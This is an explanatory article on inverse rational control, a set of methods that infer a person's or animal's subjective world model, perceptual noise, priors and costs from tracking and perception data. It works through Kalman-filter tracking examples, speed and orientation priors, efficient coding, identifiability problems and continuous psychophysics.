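# Inverse rational control: inferring subjective world models, noise and costs from sensorimotor behavior

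## Behavior that is optimal for a mistaken model

Inverse rational control is a method for inferring, from recorded behavior, what a person or animal assumes about the world, how noisy its senses are, and what it finds rewarding or costly. It belongs to a larger family of methods with an older name, inverse optimal control. Neuroscientists use these methods mostly on tasks that require continual action on uncertain information, such as following a moving target, foraging, or steering toward a place that is no longer visible. All of these methods assume that the person or animal acts as well as it can, given its own understanding of the task and what it finds rewarding or costly. That understanding may be wrong, and the aim is to find out how.

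Suppose a person uses a mouse cursor to follow a blurry dot that wanders across a screen in small random steps. If they assume the steps are bigger than they really are, they will take most of each apparent jump for real movement, even when much of it is error in their own eyesight, and their cursor will jitter as they chase it. Following the dot this closely would be optimal if it really moved as much as they assume, though an onlooker might put the jitter down to carelessness. Such mistakes seem to be fairly common. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022) fitted a model that allows for them to data from three people who had tracked a blurry target with a mouse. The step sizes these people apparently assumed could be larger or smaller than the true one.

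The literature distinguishes optimal behavior from rational behavior. Behavior is optimal if it is the best possible given how the task really works and what information is available. It is rational if it is the best choice under the agent's subjective model, meaning whatever the agent (the person or animal) assumes about how the world moves, how noisy its senses are and what its actions do. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Xaq Pitkow, one of the developers of inverse rational control, described rational behavior as "optimal but for the wrong model".

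*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) expresses the distinction as two sets of parameters. The true parameters, φ, govern what the world does, and the researcher knows them from having built the task. The internal parameters, θ, govern how the agent interprets what it senses and how it acts. For the dot, φ contains the true step size and θ the step size that the person assumes. If the two sets agree, rational behavior is also optimal. But some parameters in θ are preferences, which can't be mistaken. For example, an agent who dislikes large hand movements has an effort cost that the experimenter never put into the task.

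A brain-machine interface, which converts recorded neural activity into cursor movements, lets researchers see a correct decision produce a wrong movement, which is usually impossible to observe. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* describes neural activity that was consistently correct under the subject's internal model of the interface but sometimes moved the cursor the wrong way, because the real mapping from activity to movement was different. The cursor movements alone would not have shown that the activity was correct under the subject's model.

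### Acting on a hidden state

In its general form, the agent's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At every moment the world is in some state, here the positions of the dot and the cursor, and the agent chooses an action. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The agent receives only a noisy observation of the state. A reward function scores what happens, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

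One blurry glimpse is a poor basis for action, so a good agent uses everything it has seen and done so far. It can pack that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state, and update the belief one step at a time:

bₜ(s) ∝ O(oₜ | s; θ) × ∫ T(s | s′, aₜ₋₁; θ) bₜ₋₁(s′) ds′

The integral predicts the current state by applying the transition probabilities T, given the last action a, to the old belief over earlier states s′. The factor O is the sensory likelihood, or how probable the agent assumes the new observation o would be if the state were s. It gives more weight to the states that fit the observation. Both factors depend on θ, so an agent with the wrong θ ends up with a distorted belief even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

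An agent can treat its belief as the state of a fully observable decision problem, an equivalence that *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) relies on. The value of an action is the immediate reward the agent expects from it plus the discounted value of the beliefs the agent may hold afterwards, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest value. Nobody can compute these values exactly for most POMDPs, so much of the later work consists of approximations.

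Models of this kind differ in where they place perceptual noise. Wu and colleagues considered an animal that sees a colored cue on a food box, and they assumed that most of the uncertainty lies in the cue. The researcher sees the same cue, and the animal can be wrong about how reliable it is. Kwon and colleagues placed the noise inside the nervous system, so the researcher never sees the agent's observations. A single parameter in θ sets both how noisy those observations are and how noisy the agent assumes they are. The agent can therefore be wrong about the world but not about the noise in its own perception, a substantive assumption about animals that a reader could easily miss in the notation.

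### Estimation and control when everything is linear

There is a special case that anyone can solve exactly. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, LQG for short, the state changes linearly, all noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and costs are quadratic. Straub and colleagues write it as

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ + V εₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + W ηₜ

where x is the state, u the action, y the observation, and ε and η are random draws from a standard Gaussian. The agent wants to minimize the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. In a tracking task the matrix Q penalizes the squared distance between dot and cursor, and R penalizes large movements, so R carries the effort cost.

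The belief in an LQG problem is always Gaussian, so an estimate and its variance describe it completely. The agent updates this belief with the Kalman filter. It predicts where the dot should be, compares the prediction with what it sees, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference, called the Kalman gain, K. The agent follows each new observation almost all the way when K is near 1 and hardly reacts when K is near 0. It then chooses its action, u, with the quadratic controller, u = −L x̂, where x̂ is the current estimate and L is a fixed set of weights.

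The separation principle makes the case convenient. The agent can compute K from the dynamics and the noise alone, and L from the dynamics and the costs alone. As Straub and colleagues point out, actions still depend on perception, because the controller works on the estimate. But a mistaken belief about the size of the dot's random steps changes K but not L. A mistaken belief about the dynamics, such as that the dot has momentum, enters through A and can change both.

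### What a wrong step size costs

We can work through the dot example by hand. Suppose the dot moves along a line in random steps with standard deviation q = 1, and the agent sees it with perceptual noise of standard deviation r = 2. For now, the hand has no motor noise and movement has no cost, so the agent keeps the cursor where it thinks the dot is.

Call P the variance of the agent's prediction just before a new observation arrives. The observation cuts this to Pr²/(P + r²), and the dot's next step adds q² again. After a few steps the two effects balance, P = Pr²/(P + r²) + q², and rearranging gives

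P² − q²P − q²r² = 0

The Kalman gain is K = P/(P + r²). With q = 1 and r = 2, P is about 2.56 and K is about 0.39. An agent with the right model therefore moves its estimate about 39 percent of the way toward each new observation, and the variance of its error after the correction is about 1.56.

If the agent believes that q = 2 but the dot still takes steps of size 1, the same equation gives P of about 6.47 and a gain of about 0.62. This P is not the agent's true error variance, because it is calculated from the mistaken q. The true error variance E satisfies E = (1 − K)²(E + 1) + 4K², which gives about 1.96. The same calculation for other beliefs gives the following results.

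| Step size the agent assumes (true value 1) | Gain | Error variance the agent expects | True error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.47 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 3.31 | 2.86 |

Being wrong by a factor of two raises the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 12 percent, from about 1.25 to 1.40, but it raises the gain by more than half. An overall score therefore gives little information about which subjective model the agent holds. The cursor's moment-to-moment response to the dot is considerably more informative, which is the main reason for fitting whole recordings of movement.

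The table also shows that a mistaken model distorts an agent's beliefs about its own accuracy as well as its estimates. An agent that assumes steps of 0.5 is badly overconfident, while one that assumes steps of 2 underestimates its own accuracy.

In the basic methods, "rational" describes how the agent uses its assumptions and doesn't imply that it checks them. The agent that believes q = 2 expects its prediction errors to have a variance of about 10.5, but their actual variance is about 7. This discrepancy would be detectable over a long session, but the agent doesn't look for it because it treats θ as settled and applies Bayes' rule only to the state of the world. Adding q to the hidden state would allow the agent to learn it, but would make the problem harder.

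### The same scene from the researcher's chair

The agent has to infer the dot's position from noisy observations. The researcher knows the exact positions of the dot and the cursor, but has to infer θ without access to the agent's observations or beliefs. To score a candidate θ, the researcher has to compute the trajectory likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded behavior under that θ, by averaging over all the observations the agent might have received. The separation principle lets the agent handle perception and control one at a time, but it doesn't help the researcher here. Straub and colleagues note that the two become entangled for someone who sees only their joint result.

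In the dot example, the gain depends only on the ratio of q to r. An agent who assumes steps of 2 and noise of 2 therefore has the same gain, 0.62, as one who assumes steps of 1 and noise of 1. A researcher who assumes that people know the true step size of 1, and looks only at how fast the cursor follows on average, will conclude that the mistaken agent's eyesight is twice as sharp as it is. In this simple case, the jitter distinguishes the two agents. For a given path of the dot, the cursor scatters with a standard deviation of about 1.34 for the agent with noise of 2, against 0.67 for the agent with noise of 1. If the agent's hand is also unsteady, some of the scatter could come from the hand instead.

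Effort makes the inference harder still. Suppose that a person sees the dot perfectly but minimizes the squared gap between cursor and dot plus an effort cost of c times the squared movement, summed over steps. The best policy closes a fixed fraction of the gap per step, 1/S, where S² − S − c = 0. This is the filter equation with effort in place of perceptual noise. The fraction is 1 when c = 0 and falls to 0.39 when c = 4, which matches the gain of the first tracker above, who had poor eyesight but no effort cost. Apart from jitter and a step of delay, the two cursors lag behind the dot in the same way.

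Pitkow described the solution to Cashin-Garbutt in simple terms. Researchers build a family of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different world, and put them all into the one task the animal faced. They then find the agent that behaves most like the animal and attribute that agent's assumptions and preferences to the animal.

### Where the idea came from

The inverse question is older than its use in neuroscience. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal. Kalman assumed that the controller could measure every state variable, so the problem did not involve beliefs. A year later, in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what criterion human operators optimize in tracking tasks, if they perform optimally. They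 recognized that if the choice of loss function is unrestricted, any control system is optimal for some loss function, even an unstable system. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) later proved a precise version, showing that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost, provided that the cost may include products of state and action. Finding that a person's behavior is optimal for some cost is therefore informative only if the researcher limits which costs and subjective models are allowed.

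Engineers who studied pilots and gunners did impose limits. Their optimal control model of the human operator combined a Kalman filter with a quadratic controller and added noise in perception and movement. Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*, gives its basic assumption that a motivated, well-trained operator acts nearly optimally, subject to internal limitations and to their understanding of the task. The standard version took that understanding to be perfect. Baron and Berliner (1977), in *The Effects of Deviate Internal Representations in the Optimal Model*, dropped that assumption. Their operator could be wrong about the vehicle and the disturbances acting on it, but still knew their own limitations and goals and performed optimally "for his internal system". In one case, which resembles the dot tracker, the operator thinks the disturbance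 has twice its real bandwidth, and so expects it to fluctuate faster than it does. The predicted responses differed from those of an operator with a wrong model of the vehicle, so in principle the two mistakes could be distinguished from the operator's responses. Baron and Berliner also found that when the internal model is wrong, the system can lose its guarantee of stability.

Baron and Berliner were nonetheless wary of their own idea. The perfect-model assumption worked well for trained operators, and the noise terms already accounted for some imperfections. Their main concern was that there were infinitely many possible internal models and no rule for picking one. Modern fitting methods partly address this by using the data to select a model from a family, but the researcher still has to choose the family.

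Perception research reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its usual benchmark is the ideal observer, whose internal model matches the environment exactly and who draws the best possible inferences from noisy input. *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* gives the example of a river rafter with limited experience, whose model of currents and hidden rocks is bound to differ from the ideal one. Analyzing such a person as an ideal observer risks misreading what their brain is computing.

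The decisive step for movement was optimal feedback control. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) sought to explain why people reach their goals reliably with movements that hardly ever repeat in detail. They argued that the best strategy under uncertainty leaves alone any variation that doesn't affect the goal. The model behind their simulations, given in the paper's supplement, is an LQG problem modified only so that motor noise grows with the size of the command. Their theory helps with the inverse problem because, if people correct only the deviations that matter to them, the variation they leave uncorrected is evidence about their costs.

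The last ingredient, inverse reinforcement learning, came from machine learning. In its standard form, it infers only a reward function from behavior and assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied it to mice catching crickets and found that the animals switched among a small set of objectives during a trial. But when only rewards are fitted, a mouse's wrong guess about where a cricket will run can only appear as an odd preference. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work used inverse reinforcement learning to recover rewards with the dynamics given, or inverse optimal control to recover the internal model with the rewards given. The few attempts to recover both assumed that the agent could see the whole state. Wu and colleagues set out to infer both from an agent that could see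 only part of the state.

This does not by itself escape the trap that Obermayer and Muckler saw. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that one cannot assume that animals are rational, and that when behavior looks irrational, researchers may not have found the right reason yet. With a flexible enough subjective model, they can always find one. Wu and colleagues limit this flexibility by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task and can be wrong only about its parameters, so the model can at least fail to fit the behavior. Other researchers drop the assumption of rationality. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, reconstruct an animal's decision process as a handful of internal states with rules for moving between them, and need no prior knowledge of the animal's environment. Their method can describe an agent that isn't optimal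 for anything, but it does not identify an internal state as a belief about a dot, or give an assumed step size to compare with the true one.

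## Priors and sensory noise inferred from perceptual biases

The inverse problem is simplest when each trial consists of one judgment and nothing carries over to the next trial. The agent then doesn't need to plan ahead, and its subjective model consists only of a prior and a sensory likelihood. For example, when someone judges the speed of a pattern drifting across a screen, their visual system combines a noisy measurement of the speed with what they expected before the trial.

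When the prior and the perceptual noise are both Gaussian, perceptual inference is a single step of the Kalman filter from the dot example. The gain is K = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²), where σ₀ is the width of the prior and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a stimulus is at a distance d from the prior mean, the agent's estimates are biased toward that mean by (1 − K)d on average. They vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of Kσ. If the agent reports its estimates exactly, the researcher can get K from how the bias grows with d, then σ from the variability, and then σ₀ from K and σ. But a person's prior may not be Gaussian, and people rarely report their estimates exactly.

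### A prior for slow speeds

A low-contrast pattern usually looks slower than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed. A prior for slow speeds would explain this, because the measurement of a low-contrast pattern is noisier, so the prior has more influence on the estimate. Early Bayesian models of the effect assumed a Gaussian prior, mostly because it made the calculations easy. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, instead inferred both the shape of the prior and the noise from people's choices.

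Their method relies on an approximation. Over the narrow range of speeds v that fit a given measurement m, they treat the logarithm of the prior as a straight line with slope a. The agent's belief after the measurement is then proportional to

exp(−(v − m)²/2σ² + av)

which peaks at v = m + aσ². The bias is therefore aσ², the slope of the log prior times the squared noise. Because this shift hardly changes from trial to trial, the standard deviation of the estimates is simply σ.

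A made-up example shows how to infer the prior from biases. Suppose the log prior has a slope of −0.5 per degree per second, and the noise is 0.4 degrees per second for a clear pattern and 1 for a faint one. The biases are then −0.08 and −0.5 degrees per second. The researcher can't measure either bias directly, because the person only says which of two patterns is faster, but the faint pattern has to move 0.42 degrees per second faster than the clear one to look equally fast. The researcher gets the noise levels, 0.4 and 1, from how well the person tells apart two patterns of the same contrast. The slope is therefore −0.42/(1² − 0.4²), or −0.5. Repeating this at other speeds gives the slope at each one, and adding up the slopes gives the shape of the whole prior.

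Five people saw two drifting gratings side by side for one second and picked the faster one. The reference grating had one of two contrasts and moved at 0.5 to 12 degrees per second. The other had one of seven contrasts, and the experimenters adjusted its speed from trial to trial to find where the two looked equally fast. For all five people, the recovered prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell roughly as a power law over the middle of the range, which makes fast speeds far more probable than a Gaussian would. The noise grew roughly in proportion to speed and shrank as contrast increased. With 18 free parameters, the model fitted nearly as well as separate curves for each of the 72 conditions, which needed 144 parameters. The older models with Gaussian priors fitted much worse, and for some people they were not much better than chance.

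This recovery, like Kwon and colleagues' method, assumes that people know how noisy their own measurements are. The bias depends on the noise the person assumes, while the variability depends on the actual noise. If the person in the example overestimates their noise by a factor of two at both contrasts, a log prior with a slope of only −0.125 produces the same choices. The researcher would then infer a slope four times too steep and couldn't detect the mistake from the choices.

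The slow-speed prior, which researchers have since applied to navigation as well, has more difficulty explaining how people perceive fast patterns. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) cites some earlier evidence that the contrast effect weakens or even reverses at high speeds. In the paper's own experiment, at contrasts between 3 and 15 percent, the effect was weaker at high speeds. A prior that levels off at high speeds can produce a weaker effect, and three of Stocker and Simoncelli's five subjects seemed to have one. A reversal would need a prior that rises again at high speeds. Stocker and Simoncelli didn't see a reversal in their data but acknowledged that their model could fit one, so it would be useful to have evidence for the prior that doesn't come from fitting the model.

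*But Still It Moves* suggests that the illusion may arise without a slow-speed prior, because people may have learned how speed and contrast go together and use contrast itself as a cue to speed. An experiment that makes patterns less reliable by lowering their contrast can't distinguish the two explanations, but one that reduces reliability while keeping contrast the same can. The pattern should still look slower if people have a slow-speed prior, but its apparent speed shouldn't change if contrast is the cue.

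### Evidence from photographs and from a second task

Comparing a fitted prior with the world provides an independent check on it. This is difficult for speed, because movement on the retina depends on how people move their eyes and heads, but fairly easy for orientation. In an experiment that used Stocker and Simoncelli's method, five people, two of them experimenters, compared the average tilt of two arrays of about 37 small striped patches. The patches in uniform arrays all had the same orientation, while those in varied arrays had orientations with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. Comparisons between arrays of the same kind gave the noise, and comparisons between uniform and varied arrays gave the bias. The varied arrays looked closer to horizontal or vertical than the uniform ones did, by up to 12 degrees, and the recovered priors had peaks at horizontal and vertical.

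The experimenters then measured the orientations of edges in 653 photographs of natural scenes. Horizontal and vertical edges were the most common, and the peaks were about as high as those in the fitted priors. When the experimenters used this distribution as the prior, with nothing left to adjust, it predicted the pooled choices even better than the fitted prior had. The fitted prior had to be a smooth curve and couldn't quite reproduce the sharp peaks. People's subjective model of orientation therefore seems to be close to the true distribution.

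The other check is whether a prior fitted to one task predicts behavior in another, as it should if people really have that prior. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) tried this with faces in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. They described each face by two numbers that summarize the main ways scanned faces differ in shape. A person's prior was how probable they considered each kind of face in this two-dimensional space. Ten people did two tasks: choosing the more familiar of two faces, and picking the odd one out of three.

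Each task had its own model of the agent. In the familiarity task, the agent picks the face with the higher prior probability, with some noise in its choices. In the odd-one-out task, it considers three possible explanations. In each, two of the pictures are noisy views of the same face and the third is a different face. In 90 percent of the trials the three faces were equally far apart, so only the prior could make one explanation more probable than the others. If two faces come from a region where the agent expects many faces, a small difference between them is more likely to come from two different faces than from noise, so the agent makes finer distinctions there.

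Houlsby and colleagues inferred each person's prior over faces separately from a familiarity task and an odd-one-out task. The priors differed a great deal between people but were similar across the two tasks for the same person. Priors fitted to familiarity judgments predicted odd-one-out choices as accurately as priors fitted to those choices themselves. Replacing each prior with a single Gaussian of the same mean and spread made the predictions worse, which suggests that the priors' irregular details were real. The most obvious alternative, that people picked the least or most familiar face as the odd one out, predicted their choices poorly.

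These results are better evidence for a prior than a good fit to one task would be, though the sample was small and people gave the same answer to a repeated odd-one-out trial only 62 percent of the time. The people with the most consistent answers also had the most similar maps across tasks, so some of the remaining differences between the maps are probably noise.

### Biases that point away from the prior

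In many experiments, people perceive stimuli as further from the common values than they are, the opposite of what a Bayesian prior would usually predict. Wei and Stocker (2012), in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, argued that this bias is consistent with Bayesian perception. A sensory system with limited resources does best to devote most of them to the most common stimuli, a principle known as efficient coding. Its measurements should then be most precise where the prior is highest, so the sensory likelihood depends on the prior.

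When an edge is tilted slightly away from vertical, the observer's measurement could have come from a tilt closer to vertical or from a larger one. Measurements are noisier for larger tilts, so even a considerably larger tilt could have produced this measurement. The sensory likelihood therefore has a longer tail on the side away from vertical, which shifts the estimate in that direction.

For small noise, and an agent that reports the mean of its belief, the bias is approximately

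bias ≈ σ² (ln p)′ + (σ²)′

where p is the prior and the prime means the rate of change with the stimulus. The first term is the attraction that Stocker and Simoncelli used. The second pushes the estimate toward stimuli that the agent measures less precisely. In the simplest version of efficient coding, σ is proportional to 1/p, and the second term is then −2σ²(ln p)′. The total bias is exactly as large as the attraction alone would be but has the opposite sign. If the prior falls by 3 percent per degree away from vertical and the noise is 4 degrees, the attraction is 0.48 degrees toward vertical, the second term is 0.96 degrees away from it, and the edge looks 0.48 degrees too tilted. A researcher who assumed equal noise at all orientations would infer a prior that is lowest at vertical, where the real one is highest.

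Wei and Stocker showed that their framework accounts for repulsive biases found in earlier experiments on orientation and predicts how neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to different orientations. *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) develops the idea into a full observer model that follows entirely from the distribution of stimuli in nature.

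The formula also explains how the experiment with the striped patches could find attraction toward vertical. The variation among the patches came from the screen rather than from the brain's encoding, so it adds about the same amount to σ² at every orientation. This strengthens the attraction but doesn't change the second term, which makes varied arrays look more vertical than uniform ones. The experiment measured only this difference, so it could find attraction even if uniform arrays look too tilted.

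Hahn and Wei (2022), in *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradicting biases in perceptual estimation*, derived a general version in which the bias is the sum of three parts. The first is attraction to the prior, and the second is repulsion from the values the agent encodes most precisely. The third is a shift away from the ends of a bounded range, where there is more room for error inward than outward. They used the theory to explain biases for orientation, color and magnitude.

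If coding is efficient, researchers can infer a prior without measuring any bias. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) takes the prior to be proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of precision that is about 1/σ² here. Behavioral and neural measurements of precision gave similar curves, and both emphasized horizontal and vertical orientations, as photographs do. Because this method assumes efficient coding, it can't test that assumption. How precision should depend on the prior also varies with what the code optimizes.

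The same reasoning may extend beyond the senses. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) proves that if people encode probabilities imprecisely and decode them optimally, this pattern implies that they encode probabilities near 0 and 1 most precisely. Its model fitted perceptual judgments, risky choices and adaptation to new statistics more closely than competing models did.

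### What the responses can determine

Once the precision of encoding can vary, the researcher must infer three functions: the prior, the sensory likelihood, and the loss function, which is the agent's cost for each possible error. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, pointed out that different combinations of these can produce indistinguishable results. They proposed a systematic check for this, which researchers can also use to design better experiments.

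It is easy to see why the problem arises. Given a measurement m, the agent chooses the estimate ŝ that minimizes

∫ q(m | s) p(s) L(s, ŝ) ds

where q is the sensory likelihood and L is the loss. Only the product of the three functions matters. If we multiply the prior by any positive function of s and divide the loss by the same function, the agent's choices don't change. A person who believes that near targets are twice as common as they are will therefore behave exactly like a person with the correct prior who cares twice as much about errors on near targets. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, call such pairs metamers, the word that vision scientists use for physically different lights that look the same.

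Wei and Hahn (2024) concluded in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that, when the loss function is known, the data can determine both the prior and the encoding under broad conditions, without initial knowledge of either. This holds for estimation tasks and for choices between two options. An unknown loss function can be confounded with the prior, but data from several noise levels separate the two, whether the extra noise comes from the stimulus or from inside the observer. A later preprint, *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, presents a similar result as a response to the pessimism of earlier research.

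However, testing more noise levels could never distinguish between the two people in the example about near targets, because the product of prior and loss is the same for both at every noise level. Additional noise levels help only if the researcher restricts the loss function, for example by assuming that it depends only on the size and direction of the error.

### Training a network on the agent's own costs

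Throwing a bean bag at a target takes more physical skill than judging a speed, and a good thrower allows for their own unsteadiness. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) developed a method for tasks of this kind. The agent receives a noisy measurement m of the target's position s and intends an action a, but motor noise turns a into a response r. It should choose the a that minimizes the cost ℓ(r, s), averaged over its belief about s and its motor noise.

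The best action can be solved for exactly with squared error and a few other costs. Otherwise the researcher has to find it numerically for every trial and every candidate set of parameters, which makes the fitting extremely slow. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to output the best action for any measurement and any parameters in a wide range. Earlier work had trained a network on examples already solved by a numerical optimizer. Their network needs no solved examples because it is trained directly to minimize the agent's expected cost.

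In each training step, the program draws random parameters and measurements, and the network outputs an action for each. The program then samples 128 target positions from the agent's belief and 128 motor errors, averages the resulting costs, and adjusts the network to lower that average. The network has only about 100 hidden units, and 500,000 training steps took ten minutes.

The trained network then replaces the optimal agent in a statistical model of the responses. Because the network's output changes smoothly with the parameters, the researcher can sample parameter values with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a fast method that follows gradients. Drawing 20,000 sets of values for an experiment with 60 trials took about ten seconds. These samples show which values are plausible and how a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. On 100 simulated datasets with squared-error costs,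 inference with the network recovered the true parameters as accurately as inference with the exact solution. The network is an amortized policy for a single decision, and other researchers have trained similar networks for sequential tasks.

### Three measurements for four unknowns

Straub and colleagues assume that errors grow in proportion to size, as they roughly do for distances, durations and forces. On a logarithmic scale the noise is then Gaussian and equal everywhere. The agent has a prior with center μ₀ and width σ₀, perceptual noise σ, and motor noise σᵣ. Its belief is centered on a weighted average of the measurement and the prior:

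ln μ_post = w ln m + (1 − w) ln μ₀, where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²)

For squared-error costs, the best action is μ_post times a constant, exp(½(wσ² − 3σᵣ²)). Adding both kinds of noise gives the researcher's view of the responses:

ln r = w ln s + (1 − w) ln μ₀ + ½(wσ² − 3σᵣ²) + noise with variance w²σ² + σᵣ²

This is a straight line with equal Gaussian scatter everywhere, so its slope, intercept and scatter contain all the information in the data. These three quantities can't determine the model's four unknowns. The slope depends only on the ratio of σ₀ to σ, and the scatter only constrains a combination of perceptual and motor noise. If σ changes, σ₀ can change in proportion to preserve the slope, σᵣ can change to preserve the scatter, and μ₀ can change slightly to preserve the intercept.

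One of Straub and colleagues' simulated agents has μ₀ = 1.5, σ₀ = 0.15, σ = 0.2 and σᵣ = 0.1, which gives a slope of 0.36 and a scatter of 0.123. The equations show that these other agents would produce exactly the same distribution of responses:

| Perceptual noise | Prior width | Motor noise | Prior center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.118 | 1.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.059 | 1.46 |

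More trials would not help choose between them. Only the scatter limits the choice, because it would be too small if σ were above about 0.34. The center of the prior hardly changes from row to row. Straub and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations and dealt with it by fixing σ at its true value. In a real experiment, this would mean measuring perceptual noise in a separate task. The equations then give the other three unknowns, if the researcher knows what the agent is trying to minimize.

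### Expecting near targets or avoiding long throws

People who throw short may expect targets to be near, or they may dislike overshooting. Straub and colleagues simulated an agent that was penalized about 2.4 times as much for overshooting as for undershooting by the same distance. When they fitted both the center of the prior and the asymmetry of the cost, the plausible values included the true ones, but the two estimates were strongly correlated. A prior centered on nearer targets with a mild dislike of overshooting explained the data about as well as a prior centered farther away with a stronger dislike.

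An effort cost causes the same problem. Suppose the agent minimizes β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r², so that a smaller β means effort matters more. The best action is then β times what it would be without the effort cost. On the logarithmic scale, this adds ln β to the intercept, which already contains (1 − w) ln μ₀. At one noise level, the researcher learns the sum of the two terms but not their separate values.

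Across 100 simulated datasets with true prior centers between 2 and 5, the typical error in the fitted center was about 0.3 for plain squared-error costs, about 0.6 when the asymmetry was also unknown, and about 0.9 with an unknown effort cost. Fixing either the prior or the cost at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

Data from two levels of perceptual noise can help separate the prior from the cost, because the prior has more influence when the target is harder to see, while the cost parameter β stays the same. Straub and colleagues tested this with an agent that had an effort cost rather than an asymmetric one. They set β = 0.9, μ₀ = 1.5, σ₀ = 0.2 and σᵣ = 0.15, and simulated 45 trials with perceptual noise of 0.1 and 45 with noise of 0.2. The fit recovered both β and μ₀ precisely. With 90 trials at only one of the noise levels, the estimates were less certain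 and more strongly correlated.

The second noise level helps distinguish an effort cost from a shifted prior. At a noise of 0.2, the weight w is 0.5, and this agent gives the same responses as an agent with no effort cost and a prior centered on about 1.2. At a noise of 0.1, w is 0.8, and the agent without an effort cost would respond about 6.5 percent further on average than this one. Single responses scatter by about 17 percent, so the average of 45 trials is accurate to about 2.5 percent. The difference is therefore detectable, but not by a wide margin, and real experiments may well need more trials.

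### Bean bags, pucks and forces

Straub and colleagues also fitted seven cost functions, including asymmetric ones and symmetric ones with and without an effort cost, to data from three earlier experiments. They presented results for one person from each experiment, so these fits demonstrate the method but are not findings about people in general.

In the first experiment, people threw bean bags at targets between 3 and 11 feet away. The participant whose data are shown threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones, as we would expect if their prior were centered in the middle of the range. The fitted prior centers were close to the true average distance of 2.15 meters. An asymmetric cost function fit the data slightly better than the others.

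In the second task, participants slid a simulated puck to a target by holding down a button for the right length of time. The participant shown slid the puck slightly short, which is the pattern that was ambiguous in the simulations. The fit left the center of the prior very uncertain, and no cost function was clearly better than the rest.

In the third experiment, people produced forces between 10 and 160 newtons, and the participant whose data are shown was quite accurate. The best-fitting cost function combined absolute error with an effort cost, and one of the asymmetric functions fitted worst. But the inferred center of the prior varied greatly with the choice of cost function. A researcher who tried only one function, as many do with squared error, could have reported a precise prior that depended mostly on that choice. Straub and colleagues recommend that experimenters include several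 levels of perceptual noise and keep either the prior or the costs constant across them.

Their method also requires a model that lets the program draw samples of the agent's belief. The log-normal model meets this requirement for magnitudes such as distance and force, but it doesn't suit circular quantities such as orientation.

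## Continuous target tracking in place of separate trials

Some of the methods for single judgments work only if the researcher already knows how noisy a person's perception is. Researchers usually measure this noise with a forced-choice task, in which the person picks one of a fixed set of answers on every trial. Suppose a blob of light appears twice in quick succession, and the person says whether the second one was to the left or right of the first. If each look gives a measurement with perceptual noise σ, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 σ. For a true offset Δ, the probability of a correct answer is then Φ(Δ/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 76 percent when Δ equals σ, so the offset at which a person is right 76 percent of the time, called their threshold, is a direct estimate of their perceptual noise.

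Finding the threshold takes many trials because each answer provides at most one bit of information. Even a researcher who tested only the best offset would know σ to within about 19 percent after 100 trials, and would need 400 trials to halve that error. In practice, the researcher has to try several offsets and start again for each new stimulus. Straub and colleagues point out that untrained people tend to lose interest, which makes their answers more variable, so laboratories often rely on a few highly trained observers.

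Continuous psychophysics replaces the separate trials with one longer task. A target moves at random, and the person follows it with a mouse, a finger or their gaze. Someone who can see the target should also be able to point at it, so their tracking should get worse as it becomes harder to see. Each video frame acts as a very small trial.

### Six blobs in a field of noise

*3D motion* (Bonnen, 2018) describes the experiment that introduced this approach, which Bonnen and four colleagues first published in 2015. The engineers who modeled pilots also used tracking tasks, but not to measure eyesight. Bonnen's target was a blob with a Gaussian brightness profile, on a background of flickering random pixels. It came in six widths, with standard deviations from 11 to 29 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). All six gave off the same total light, so the wider blobs were fainter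 at the center and harder to locate.

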